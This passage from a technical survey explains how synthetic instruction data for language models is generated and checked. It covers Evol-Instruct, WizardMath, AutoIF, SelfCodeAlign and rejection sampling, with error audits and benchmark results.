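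Making problems easier helped almost as much as making them harder. A Mistral 7B model trained on the original problems scored 59.7% on GSM8K and 15.1% on MATH. Adding one round of easier problems raised these scores to 71.9% and 30.3%, and adding one round of harder problems raised them to 73.7% and 33.4%. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from having more problems with solutions by GPT-4, whatever their difficulty. All five rounds together gave 81.2% and 46.2%.

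The reward models come in at the second stage, reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own solutions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The instruction reward model scores a problem for difficulty and clear definition, and it learned from GPT-4's rankings of evolved problems. The process reward model scores each step of a solution, and it learned from GPT-4's judgements of whether steps were correct. The overall reward for a problem $q$ and a solution $a$ is

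$$r = r^q \cdot \min_i r^a_i$$

where $r^q$ is the problem's score and $r^a_i$ is the score of step $i$. Taking the minimum means that one bad step spoils the solution.

In one test problem, a farm has 30 cows and 10 sheep, and a zoo has 60 cows and 20 sheep. The model worked out the numbers correctly but left the zoo's sheep out of the final sum and gave 100 animals instead of 120. The process reward model scored the first six steps above 0.9 and the faulty sum at 0.11, and its lowest score was 0.06. A reward model that judged only the whole solution gave the solution 0.89.

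| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 82.8% | 48.1% |
| With step scores | 87.2% | 52.7% |
| With step scores and problem scores | 90.7% | 55.4% |

Scoring the problems improves results even though $r^q$ is the same for every solution to a problem, so it can't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. Presumably it works as a weight, so that the model learns less from badly defined problems. This makes *WizardMath* an early case where checking the task improved results separately from checking the answer.

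Both reward models were trained on judgements from GPT-4, which had also written the problems and the first-stage solutions. If GPT-4 makes a mistake consistently, its judgements will probably repeat it. The reward models are also used only after the student has trained on the 418,000 examples, so they don't prevent it from learning the wrong answers in that data.

### Searching for a better rewriting prompt

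People had to design new operations for code and again for mathematics. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, automated this work with a method they call Auto Evol-Instruct. It begins with a general prompt that has a model list ways to make the given instruction harder, plan a rewrite, carry it out, and correct anything unreasonable. A second model, the optimiser, then improves that prompt:

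1. The first model evolves a batch of ten instructions, for one or more rounds.
2. The optimiser reads the results and describes what went wrong, for example that a task did not get any harder.
3. The optimiser revises the prompt to fix the problem. It does the analysis and revision five times, giving five candidate prompts.
4. Each candidate rewrites the same 50 test instructions, and a model answers the results.
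5. The candidate with the lowest failure rate becomes the new prompt.

The search stops after ten steps, or sooner if the failure rate no longer falls. The winning prompt then rewrites the whole dataset. The failure rate of a candidate prompt $e$ is

$$\lambda_e = \frac{\sum_{r \in R_e} F(r)}{|D|}$$

where $D$ is the set of test instructions and $R_e$ is the set of replies to their rewritten versions. $F(r)$ is 1 if the reply $r$ indicates a failure and 0 if it does not. With 50 test instructions, each failure adds two percentage points.

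The method depends on $F$, which detects failures by checking replies for certain phrases. A reply counts as a failure if it opens with words such as "Understood" or "Thank you" and ends with a question mark, because the model has probably received a statement instead of a task. A reply that opens with "Sure" and ends with a question mark, or that contains "please provide", also counts as a failure, because the task is probably missing something.

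These are sensible clues. One instruction asked the model to classify a dog, a cat and an ant. The rewritten version specified seven categories and a list of criteria but left out the animals. The model replied that there were no objects to classify and asked for a list, so the rule correctly marked the task as infeasible. Another rewritten task asked for technology headlines from a news service, and the model replied "Sure" and asked which service to use. If it had chosen a service and written the code, the same task would have counted as a success.

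The failure rate therefore measures how often the model asks for help. A prompt can lower it by producing clearer tasks, or by producing faulty tasks that the model answers without asking for help. Zeng and colleagues found evolved mathematics problems that contradicted themselves. If a problem gave two conflicting prices and the model calculated an answer from one without mentioning the conflict, its response would trigger none of the rules. The optimiser may detect such a problem when it reads a batch, but the choice between candidate prompts depends only on the phrases that the rules match.

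For the smaller models that Zeng and colleagues trained, the prompts it found still produced better training data than the hand-written ones on most tests.

| Training data | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | AlpacaEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 56.9% | 57.9% | 6.88 | 84.1% |
| Evol-Instruct | 63.2% | 61.6% | 6.80 | 86.7% |
| Auto Evol-Instruct | 70.7% | 65.9% | 7.51 | 84.4% |

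The search explains only part of this. When GPT-3.5 did the rewriting, the general starting prompt already gave 62.7% on GSM8K, and the search raised this to 64.4%. Switching to GPT-4 raised it to 70.7%. The search took only about 6,000 extra requests.

As the search continued, the trained model's score rose at first but fell rapidly after 12 steps. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the prompt had filled up with superfluous instructions. Another possibility is that the search had begun to reduce the telltale phrases without improving the tasks.

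### Adding a verifier

*VeriEvol* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which shares authors with *WizardLM*, builds on Evol-Instruct and adds a test of the answer between rewriting and training. It rewrites mathematics questions about images such as diagrams and charts. Before its answer is tested, a new question must pass five checks: it has to be based on something visible, agree with the image, be impossible to answer from the text alone, be harder than the original, and differ from the questions already accepted.

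Two solvers then work on the question separately, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. A verifier tries to refute the answer, for instance by substituting it into the question and looking for a contradiction. Where possible, the system runs the conditions as short Python checks, and other tools compare the quantities in the answer with the image. Another model then weighs the objections and keeps the answer, corrects it or rejects the example. At the end, the system rejects the example if even one check fails. This is stricter than WizardLM, which rejected answers only when their wording looked suspicious.

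Li and colleagues measured the effects of evolving questions and verifying answers separately. Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, they ran reinforcement learning separately on three datasets. The average score over five tests of visual mathematics was 55.24 with the original questions, 57.06 with evolved questions and unverified answers, and 59.12 with evolved questions and verified answers. Verifying the answers added slightly more (2.06 points) than evolving the questions (1.82). They lacked the resources to repeat the verifier test with equal amounts of data, so some of the gain from verification may have another cause.

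Their process also has the student model try each question several times. It drops questions the student always gets right, which are too easy, and questions the student never gets right, which may be too hard or have a wrong recorded answer. *DéjàQ* (2026) applies a similar idea during training. A model keeps rewriting problems, and a new version replaces an old one only if it scores higher on how much the student can learn from it. Malformed and unsolvable problems score low and drop out. *Code2Math* (2026) has an agent that can run code do the rewriting.

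## How wrong, inconsistent and infeasible examples arise

Nearly half of the examples that GPT-3 wrote for Self-Instruct had something wrong with them. Wang and colleagues estimated this from 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one instance of each. One author judged the instruction, the input and the output separately.

| Question | Yes | Sampling range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% | 88–96% |
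| Is the input suitable for the instruction? | 79% | 73–85% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% | 51–65% |
| Are all the parts sound? | 54% | 47–61% |

The ranges come from the usual formula, $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/200}$, which accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes by the labeller. Only one person labelled the examples, so there are no other judgements to compare. Some of the judgements look generous. For instance, one example that Wang and colleagues print as valid explains how to tie shoelaces by wrapping the lace around the shoe several times and tucking in the loose end.

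The percentages also show roughly where the faults were. Of the 200 examples, 184 had a valid instruction and 158 had a suitable input, so between 142 and 158 had both. GPT-3 answered 108 of these correctly, or 68% to 76% of them. Of the 92 faulty examples, at least 42 had a fault in the instruction or input.

### Likely text instead of checked text

The method works because the likely text that a language model writes is often correct, but no step looks up a fact or repeats a calculation. One Self-Instruct task asks how somebody can buy a car with bitcoins without revealing their identity. In GPT-3's answer, the buyer prepares the payment but leaves it unsigned, and the seller signs it with the seller's own private key. This payment would fail because only the buyer's key can authorise spending the buyer's coins, but the answer reads like a competent explanation.

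A mistake also becomes part of the text that the model continues. In a math problem from Zeng and colleagues, Sandra has 36 oranges and Emily has seven times as many, which is 252, but the problem gives Emily 36 to the power of 7, or about 78 billion. The next rewrite still has an enormous number of oranges.

A model asked to rewrite an instruction can also answer it instead, because a reply is the most likely text to follow a request. When a model had to make "Explain why the sun appears red at sunset" harder, it wrote a passage about Rayleigh scattering, the physics behind the colour. The answering model then thanked the user for the information. In another case, the original problem is about Marcus, who will pay at most $130 for shoes and finds a $120 pair at 30% off. The question is how far below his limit he stays. The shoes cost $84, so the answer is $46. The rewritten version has no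 question and instead contains a solution with the wrong answer, $36.43.

### Writing the task before solving it

Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct both finish the instruction before producing the answer, and neither method repairs an instruction if its task has no answer. People who set mathematics problems, by contrast, usually solve them while writing them so that the numbers work out.

A problem about owls in the appendix to Zeng and colleagues' work shows what can happen. In the earlier version, each owl in a barn makes 7 hoots a minute, and 15 hoots a minute come out of the barn. The question is how many owls are hooting. The answer would be

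$$\frac{15}{7} \approx 2.14$$

which is not a whole number of owls. With 14 or 21 hoots, the problem would have been fine. Zeng and colleagues label this version the original, but it was probably the product of an earlier rewrite, since it measures the hoots in decibels, a unit of loudness.

The next rewrite has these conditions:

- Some owls make 10 hoots a minute.
- Others make 5 hoots a minute.
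- The barn is 100 metres from a construction site.
- Listeners hear 20 hoots a minute from the barn.
- Each owl makes 7 hoots a minute, measured in decibels.

The rewriting model added two new rates, 10 and 5 hoots a minute, but kept the original statement that each owl makes 7. These rates contradict each other, so the task is infeasible.

A solver can still get an answer by ignoring part of the problem. If it ignores the rate of 7, one owl making 10 hoots and two making 5 each add up to 20, which gives three owls. If it ignores the rates of 10 and 5, it gets 20/7, or about 2.86, which a careless solver might round to three. Two attempts could therefore agree on "three" for different reasons, even though the problem has no answer.

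The owl problem comes from a test in which Zeng and colleagues rewrote 200 GSM8K problems with their general starting prompt and used a model to find and sort the faults. They give examples of each kind of fault but no counts, so the error rate can't be calculated from them. The model's explanations are also unreliable. Its explanation for the owl problem cites an erratic jump in complexity and lists the decibels and the barn's location as new, although the earlier version had both. It doesn't mention that the hooting rates contradict each other.

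### Adding conditions without testing them

A new condition has to be compatible with every condition already in the task, so more conflicts become possible as the task gets longer. The original method has no separate step to check for them.

In another of the mathematics problems, a restaurant orders 1,000 kilograms of beef at 8 dollars a pound and twice as much chicken at 3 dollars a kilogram. The problem then gives the price of chicken as 2 dollars a kilogram, and adds that the beef costs more in total than the chicken. The rewrite keeps both chicken prices and supplies a formula for the final cost:

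$$(1000 \times 2 \times 3) + (1000 \times 8 \times 0.45)$$

The second part is wrong because it multiplies by 0.45 to convert a price per pound into a price per kilogram. A pound is about 0.45 kilograms, so it should divide. The beef should cost about $17,600, but the formula gives $3,600. That is less than the $6,000 for the chicken, which breaks the condition that the beef costs more. The model that classified the faults flagged the two chicken prices, but it attributed the contradiction to the rewrite when it was already in the earlier version.

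Asking a model to make a problem harder can also produce silly conditions. In one problem, a man called Nedy can eat 800 grams of crackers from Monday to Thursday. In the rewritten version, he eats them only after 5 pm, standing on one foot, blindfolded and reciting the alphabet backwards. The rewrite also replaces the 800 grams with an unknown amount, *y*, which removes a number needed to solve the problem.

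### Missing and invented material

Many requests on the web refer to a picture, file or passage beside them on the page. A text model learns the wording of such requests and can reproduce it without the material. *Donkii* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023), a study of errors in instruction data, includes an example where the instruction is to recognise a bird's species, but the input is only the words "Image of a bird" in angle brackets. The output names a Western Great Egret and adds its Latin name. A filter that looks for the word "image" in the instruction would miss this example because the word is in the input.

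When a task lacks the text it needs, the generator sometimes invents that text in its answer. One Self-Instruct task is to identify an author's attitude towards part-time work, but it includes no text by the author. GPT-3 wrote a paragraph about part-time work in the output and then concluded that its author seemed positive. The labeller marked the input as unsuitable and the output as correct. In the sample of 200, at least eight examples had an acceptable output but a fault in the instruction or input, so even a perfect check of the outputs would not have removed them.

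Rewriting can also drop material from the original. In the classification task about a dog, a cat and an ant, the animals were in the input, but the rewriting model expanded only the instruction, which left nothing to classify. Another problem gives enough information to work out that Talia's father is 36. Its rewrite defines an unknown, *X*, in terms of the parents' ages, but contains no ages and no question.

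The request for news headlines had a different fault, which Zeng and colleagues call insufficient qualification. Like the original request, the rewrite did not name a news service, so it made the task longer without adding the one detail it needed. In tasks set in a software environment, an invented file or tool can make the task infeasible.

### Using the same model for the task and the answer

If one model writes both the task and the answer, a misunderstanding can affect both in the same way. Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It might ask for the population of Australia's capital and answer with the population of Sydney. The question and answer fit together, and asking the same model to check the answer probably wouldn't help.

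A different model may correctly name Canberra as the capital but still answer a task that contradicts itself. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, tested this by having a model plant contradictions in sound problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They checked the results by hand and counted how often other models flagged the contradictory problems as unsolvable.

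| Model | Sound AIME problems solved | Contradictory AIME problems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 95.0% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 85.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.1 (low reasoning effort) | 61.7% | 42.5% |

Of the three models, Gemini 3 was the best at solving problems but the worst at detecting that a problem had no solution. The gap matters more than the exact figures, because there were only 47 contradictory problems and the models are about a year old. Gemini 3 did better on logic puzzles and mazes, flagging at least 90% of the unsolvable cases in every type that Peng and colleagues tried. A contradiction in a wordy mathematics problem seems much harder to detect than a maze with no way out.

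Peng and colleagues also found that models did not learn to flag unsolvable problems unless their training data included some. This makes WizardLM's rule against short replies containing "sorry" look worse, because the rule removes examples of a model correctly saying that a task is infeasible.

### How faults compound

Evol-Instruct uses the result of one rewrite as the starting point for the next, so a fault can pass from round to round. Suppose that 90% of sound tasks survive each rewrite, that the chance is the same every time, and that a broken task never recovers. The share still sound after four rewrites is

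$$0.9^4 = 0.6561$$

or about 66%. The 90% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If 97% survived each rewrite, about 89% would survive four, and if 80% did, only 41% would. Keeping the earlier versions dilutes the damage. In a dataset with equal numbers of originals and tasks from each of four rounds, a 90% survival rate would leave about 82% of the tasks sound, provided all the originals were.

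Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RePro*, measured how often a single rewrite produces a feasible problem. They tested three existing methods that rewrite GSM8K and MATH problems so that models can't rely on having memorised them, and 94% to 99% of the rewritten problems were feasible, depending on the method and the source. However, at least some of these methods try to leave the underlying problem unchanged, and a rewrite that has to add difficulty probably breaks more tasks.

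*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper decline in R-Zero, a training loop that starts with two copies of one model. One copy writes mathematics questions and the other tries to solve them. The question writer gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's attempts agree on an answer, which is meant to favor moderately difficult questions. But a missing or contradictory condition can also split the solver's answers, so the reward may encourage faulty questions too.

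Li and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each round of R-Zero and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge them. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, equivalent to a relative drop of about 15% per round. Unlike Evol-Instruct, R-Zero writes new questions each round, and its question writer changes as it trains. R-Zero's filter keeps questions with middling agreement, but only 28% of the questions that passed it in the fifth round were valid.

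### What people found in Alpaca

Alpaca's data came from a better model than GPT-3, but people soon found many faults in it. A community project called Alpaca-cleaned corrected part of the dataset with rules and manual edits. The rules could find surface problems such as empty responses and inconsistent formats. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023) point out in *CoachLM* that the rules couldn't reliably detect irrelevant responses or infeasible instructions.

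Liu and colleagues had 17 language experts examine 6,000 Alpaca examples, and the experts found deficiencies in 46.8%. This figure is much too high to use as an error rate because the experts looked for responses that lacked warmth or detail as well as for factual mistakes and infeasible instructions, so a correct but curt answer could count as deficient. The work took 129 person-days. At that pace, examining all 52,000 examples would take more than 1,100 person-days, which helps explain why so few people have audited such datasets in full.

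Weber-Genzel and colleagues used a narrower definition of error. They took 300 Alpaca examples that were missing from the cleaned dataset and paired each with the most similar cleaned example. Three of the researchers compared the pairs without knowing which version was which, and discussed them until they agreed that one was clearly worse or gave up. All three considered 146 examples erroneous. This doesn't give an error rate for Alpaca either, because the sample contained only examples that the cleaners had changed or removed.

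Expert annotators sometimes missed crucial details and changed their minds during discussion. The single labeller in the Self-Instruct audit had no such discussion and might well have missed some errors too.

### Newer generators

The error rates from Self-Instruct and Alpaca, and the faults that Zeng and colleagues catalogued, describe generators from 2022 to 2024. Error rates in audits from 2025 and 2026 are mostly lower, but those audits cover different kinds of data, and several include only examples that had already passed a check.

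*When2Call* (2025) generated questions and answers about when a model should use a software tool, and its team revised the prompts after inspecting each batch. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) generated competitive programming tasks and compared the outputs of several solutions to each. *Agent-R²* (2026) generated office-style assignments, each based on a planned workflow. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) used a model to look for clear factual errors in a small sample of answers and checked disputed claims against outside sources.

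| Audit | Sound tasks | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| *When2Call* | 82% of 100 | 94% of 150 |
| *X-Coder*, after checks | 90% of 150 | 87% of 150 |
| *Agent-R²*, after checks | 86% of 100 | not measured |
| *Code2Math*, after checks | 82% to 100%, depending on the model | not measured separately |
| *RePro*, three earlier rewriting methods | 94% to 99% feasible | 80% to 95% |
| *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* | not measured | 73% of 40 |

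"Sound" means something different in almost every row. In *Agent-R²*, for instance, the other 14 tasks were on the right topic, but some left out or changed something the workflow required. The last row has a sampling range of 57% to 84%, and its judge could also be wrong. Still, the better audits suggest that recent generators can write a sound task most of the time, at least in a narrow domain and with some checking.

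It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the checking. Wu and colleagues discarded about 37% of their tasks because GPT-5 never passed the tests for them, assuming that such tasks were probably ambiguous or incomplete. If 90% of the remaining tasks were well defined, the share before that step was somewhere between 57%, if every discarded task was faulty, and 94%, if every discarded task was well defined but too hard for GPT-5.

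## Execution checks and rejection sampling

Codex solved far more HumanEval problems in a hundred attempts than in one, as Chen and colleagues found. Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct make no use of this, because they draw only one answer per task. Rejection sampling draws several answers and keeps only those that a verifier accepts:

```
for each task:
    draw k answers from the model, with some randomness
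    run each answer against the check
    if any pass: keep one of them (or all of them)
    if none pass: drop the task
```

Without the randomness, as in Self-Instruct, ten attempts at a task would produce the same answer ten times.

### The chance that a task survives

Suppose that each answer to a task passes the check with probability $p$, independently of the others. One answer fails with probability $1-p$, and all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The task survives in every other case, so

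$$P(\text{at least one pass}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Take an easy task with $p = 0.5$ and a hard one with $p = 0.05$, and draw ten answers to each:

$$1-0.5^{10} \approx 0.999, \qquad 1-0.95^{10} \approx 0.401$$

If the pool starts with 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones, about 999 easy and 401 hard ones remain, so the share of hard tasks falls from half to 29%. Keeping every passing answer skews the data much more, since the procedure then collects about 5,000 answers to easy tasks and 500 to hard ones.

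| Answers drawn | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 99% | 63% |

Drawing more answers reduces the tilt toward easy tasks, but drawing a hundred takes ten times as much compute as drawing ten, and nearly all the extra answers to easy tasks are wasted. Stopping at the first pass reduces this waste, since the easy task needs two attempts on average and the hard one needs twenty.

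A task with $p = 0$ never survives, whether it is infeasible, too hard for the generator or paired with a faulty test.

### Code Llama's 14,000 examples

*Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper to apply this procedure to Self-Instruct data. Meta had few coding examples in the instruction data for this family of programming models, because hiring professional developers to write them is expensive. Llama 2 70B, a general-purpose model, wrote questions in the style of a programming interview. The much smaller Code Llama 7B then wrote unit tests and ten Python solutions for each question, and the first solution to pass the tests went into the dataset.

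| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Written by Llama 2 70B | 62,000 |
| After removing exact duplicates | about 52,000 |
| With a solution that passed its tests | about 14,000 |

About 520,000 solutions yielded 14,000 examples. Only 27% of the questions produced an example, and if they had all been equally hard, the formula would put $p$ at about 3%. That seems too low for a model that solved 33.5% of HumanEval at the first attempt and 59.6% within ten. More likely, $p$ was reasonably high for some questions and close to zero for many others, because the question was too hard or too vague or the model had written a bad test. Rozière and colleagues used the 7B model because, for the same computing budget, generating ten solutions per question with it worked better than generating fewer with their 34B model.

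They tested the data by training models with and without it. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the 13B model's score rose from 20.4% to 40.2% when the prompt contained no worked examples, and from 46.2% to 49.4% when it contained three. The 7B model's scores changed by a point or less. The 13B model's large gain without examples came mostly from learning to put its code in the format the benchmark required. They didn't train a model on unfiltered solutions, so the experiment can't show whether running the tests was worthwhile.

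### SelfCodeAlign

*SelfCodeAlign* (Wei, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) ran that comparison. In its method, a single model does all the writing and is then trained on the result, as in the original Self-Instruct. The main experiment used CodeQwen1.5-7B, an Alibaba code model without instruction tuning.

1. **Seed code.** The process starts from 5.4 million Python functions in The Stack, a public collection of openly licensed code. Each function includes a short description of what it does. Filters reduce these to about 250,000, for example by dropping functions that fail a type checker, have poor descriptions, closely resemble another function or overlap with a benchmark. They also drop functions that return nothing, because a test needs a value to compare.
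2. **Concepts.** The model reads a function and lists the programming ideas in it.
3. **Task.** The model writes a new task from those concepts, a difficulty level and a type of program. A random draw sets the last two.
4. **Answers and tests.** The model writes several answers to the task, each with its own tests.
5. **Sandbox.** A server runs each answer against its tests in isolation. One passing answer, picked at random, goes into the training data.

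One seed function, for instance, extracts the domain from an email address. The model listed "domain extraction from email addresses", "URL manipulation" and "string manipulation" as its concepts, and wrote a task for a whole class of tools that handle email addresses and URLs. One test checks that `test@example.com` gives `example.com`. The model skipped the test for the method that opens a web page in a browser, and noted this in a comment.

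With the concepts step, the trained model scored 65.2% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests. It scored 59.8% when the model wrote tasks directly from the seed code.

A pass in the sandbox means that the code ran without crashing and returned the expected values on a handful of inputs. The same model writes the code and the expected values, so the same mistake can appear in the task description, the code and the test. Another of the printed tasks is to count the non-overlapping occurrences of one string in another, and its description gives the count for "aba" in "abababa" as 3. The correct count is 2, since 3 includes overlapping occurrences. The model's function moves along the text one letter at a time, so it also counts overlapping occurrences and returns 3, which matches the test's expected value. A correct function would return 2 and fail the test.

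Good answers can also fail because of trivial mistakes in the tests. In an example from a smaller model, StarCoder2-3B, the task is to compute the average word length in a text file. The test has the right expected value for its sample sentence, 4.0, but it never saves the sentence to a file before trying to open `sample.txt`, so it would crash in any sandbox that doesn't already contain a file of that name.

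### What the sandbox added

To measure the effect of the sandbox, Wei and colleagues generated tasks and answers as usual from 37,000 of the seed functions, then trained the model on different selections of the answers.

| Training answers | Examples | Share that passed their tests | HumanEval+ pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the untuned model) | 0 | | 45.7% |
| Only failing answers | 15,600 | 0% | 57.9% |
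| Random answers | 15,600 | 24.2% | 61.6% |
| Random answers | 27,700 | 24.1% | 61.6% |
| Only passing answers | 15,600 | 100% | 65.2% |

The results are in the order one would hope for, and passing answers beat a larger set of random ones. But the models trained on the three selections of 15,600 solved 95, 101 and 107 of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, and another training run could plausibly have shifted a margin of only six problems.

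Training only on failing answers worked surprisingly well. It added 20 problems to the 75 that the untuned model solved, compared with 32 for training only on passing answers. Some of the failing answers were probably good code with a bad test, like the word-length program. Much of the rest of the gain presumably came from the model learning to treat a request as a task, which a wrong answer can teach almost as well as a right one.

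The comparison also does not separate the filter's effect on answer quality from its effect on which tasks are included. Passing answers exist only for the 15,600 of 27,700 tasks that the model solved at least once. If the random selection had covered those same tasks, about 43% of its answers should have passed, because all the passing answers belong to them. Only 24.2% passed, the same as in the full set, so the random selection evidently included tasks that the model had never solved. The model trained on passing answers was therefore given better answers and also easier or clearer tasks, and the six extra problems could be due to either.

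The full run used all 250,000 seeds and produced 74,000 examples, which brought the model to 67.1% on HumanEval+. Wei and colleagues also trained the same model on equal amounts of unfiltered data from stronger teachers. It scored 65.9% when trained on GPT-4o's answers to the same tasks, and 59.1% when trained on a public recreation of WizardCoder's Evol-Instruct data with answers by GPT-3.5. The lead over GPT-4o's answers is only two problems, but it is striking that a 7-billion-parameter model could match a stronger teacher by checking its own work. Scores rose less on other benchmarks, from 19.3% to 22.4% on recent programming-contest problems and from 38.4% to 39.0% on a test of editing existing code.

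Generating the data takes most of the computing time. For 37,000 seeds, generation took an estimated seven hours on four A100 GPUs, while training on the result took half an hour. With a 33-billion-parameter model, generation took an estimated 83 hours.

### Larger tested datasets

By 2025, developers were publishing much larger datasets of tested code. *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025) contains 5 million examples, each labelled with unit tests, the results of running them and a model's assessment of the answer. Users can choose how strictly to filter the examples using these labels.

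KodCode, another dataset from 2025, has 487,000 problems, ranging from simple exercises to competitive programming. As *SecPI* (2026) describes it, each problem has a solution, a test suite and a record of how many of up to ten attempts by GPT-4o passed every test. That record is a direct estimate of $p$, so a user can undo some of the tilt towards easy tasks by picking more of the problems with low pass rates. The estimate is too generous for hard problems, however. The recorded rates start at 0.1, meaning one pass in ten, so problems that GPT-4o never solved are missing. If a problem with a true $p$ of 0.05 makes it into the data after ten attempts, its recorded rate will on average be

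$$\frac{0.05}{1-0.95^{10}} \approx 0.125$$

or two and a half times the true rate.

According to *CodeScaler* (2026), KodCode also requires tests with full branch coverage, meaning that they run every branch in the solution. This rules out tests that exercise only the simplest path, but it can't detect a missing branch. If a solution needs to handle an empty list separately and doesn't, the tests can cover every branch without trying an empty list.

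*rStar-Coder* (2025) starts from 37,754 competition problems written by human experts, each with at least one reference solution, and has a model write new ones. The new problems come without solutions or tests, and some may be unsolvable. The pipeline therefore relies on "mutual verification", in which several independent solutions have to agree on the output for a test input. *CodeScaler* rates this as more robust than KodCode's method but notes that solutions often disagree on the hardest test inputs, so the procedure tends to discard them. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), human experts judged 53.6% of the model-written tests they reviewed to be correct but incomplete.

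### AutoIF: writing a checker for each instruction

The benchmark IFEval uses hand-written programs to check 25 kinds of instruction, such as limits on length or format. *Self-Play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AutoIF, a method in which a model writes the checking programs, so that many more kinds of instruction can be checked.

AutoIF starts with a small set of hand-written instructions that each contain one constraint, such as answering with words that begin with B. A model rewrites them into new instructions, as in Self-Instruct. For each instruction, the model then writes several checking programs and several test cases, which are sample responses labelled as obeying or breaking the constraint. Any of these may be wrong, so AutoIF tests them against each other. It keeps a program only if the program's results match the labels of more than half of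 the test cases, and a test case only if more than half of the programs produce a result that matches its label. It discards any instruction left without a program or a test case.

Suppose the instruction is to keep the response under 20 characters, and the model writes three programs and three test cases. The last test case has exactly 20 characters, which is one too many.

| Checking program | "Yes" (obeys) | "It depends on the weather." (breaks) | "The answer is twelve" (breaks) | Correct verdicts |
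|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 characters | correct | correct | correct | 3 of 3 |
| At most 20 characters | correct | correct | wrong | 2 of 3 |
| Fewer than 20 words | correct | wrong | wrong | 1 of 3 |
| Programs that agree | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | |

The vote correctly removes the program that counts words. But it also discards the third test case, the only one that separates the exact program from the slightly wrong one, so both of those programs remain. As with the competition problems, a majority vote is good at removing gross errors but tends to remove the most demanding tests too.

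AutoIF then has the model translate each surviving program back into an instruction without seeing the original. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, compares the two instructions, and AutoIF drops the instruction if they contradict each other. A program that counted words would be translated into an instruction about words, so this step gives a second chance to catch the error. A translation that read "at most 20 characters" might well pass, because it is so close to the original.

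The method next combines each instruction with real requests that ChatGPT users had shared online, and samples several responses to each combination. To pass, a response must satisfy more than half of the instruction's checking programs. In the example, a response of exactly 20 characters would fail because it would satisfy only one of the two remaining programs.

Some added instructions don't suit the user's request. If a user asks for a news article and the added instruction limits the answer to two words, a response can obey the limit and still be useless. The checking programs can't detect this, so AutoIF also has the model score how well the request, instruction and response fit together from 1 to 10, and drops anything below 8. When Qwen2-72B, a large Alibaba model, generated the samples, only 28% passed this step. Of 123,000 samples before quality control, 10,000 became training examples.

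### AutoIF's results

Dong and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2-7B on the data in three ways. The simplest was ordinary instruction tuning on responses that passed. The other two added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. One took its pairs from the passing and failing responses already in the pipeline, and the other used new responses the model wrote during training.

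IFEval has about 500 prompts. The scores below are the share of prompts for which a model met every constraint, under the more lenient of two marking rules. FollowBench includes open-ended instructions that no simple program can check, so GPT-4 grades the responses.

| Training of Qwen2-7B | IFEval, data by Qwen2-72B | FollowBench, data by Qwen2-72B | IFEval, data by GPT-4 | FollowBench, data by GPT-4 |
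|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6% | 52.3% | 43.6% | 52.3% |
| Passing responses | 44.5% | 53.3% | 52.9% | 55.1% |
| Added pairs from the pipeline | 44.7% | 54.0% | 59.3% | 54.4% |
| Added pairs from new responses | 46.6% | 56.6% | 59.5% | 55.7% |

With data from Qwen2-72B, training on the passing responses alone raised the IFEval score by less than a point, or about five prompts. The larger gains came from training on pairs of one passing and one failing response, so the failures were worth keeping. The rise in FollowBench scores suggests that training on checkable constraints also helps models follow some that aren't checkable.

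GPT-4's data led to much higher scores on IFEval. The larger number of examples (25,000) is probably not the main reason, because a sixty-fourth of GPT-4's preference pairs already brought the score to nearly 55%. In AutoIF, the model that writes the data has to invent constraints, program the checks and judge the results, and a stronger model should do each of these better.

Dong and colleagues also removed the quality checks one at a time from the best Qwen2-72B setup.

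| Check removed | Change on IFEval | Change on FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| Translation back into an instruction | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Score for how well request and instruction fit | −1.4 | −1.3 |
| Programs and test cases checked against each other | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| All of them | −2.2 | −2.6 |

The whole method had added 3.0 points on IFEval, so most of that gain disappears without the checks. The differences are small and the benchmark is small, but they are all in the same direction on both tests. Dong and colleagues also varied the share of checking programs that a response had to satisfy. The trained model did best at 80% and worse at 100%, probably because the strictest setting left less data and let a single faulty program reject a good response.

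The method also improved large models trained on data they had generated themselves. Qwen2-72B rose from 80.4% to 82.3% on IFEval, and Meta's LLaMA3-70B from 83.8% to 85.6%.

### Provers in place of tests

Some programming languages let a developer write a specification, a precise statement of what a function must do. A prover then checks, without test cases, that the code meets the specification for every permitted input. The code must be in a form the prover can process, often with hints that spell out intermediate steps, and such code is rare. F*, a language with a built-in prover, accounts for less than 0.002% of the files in a large public collection of code.

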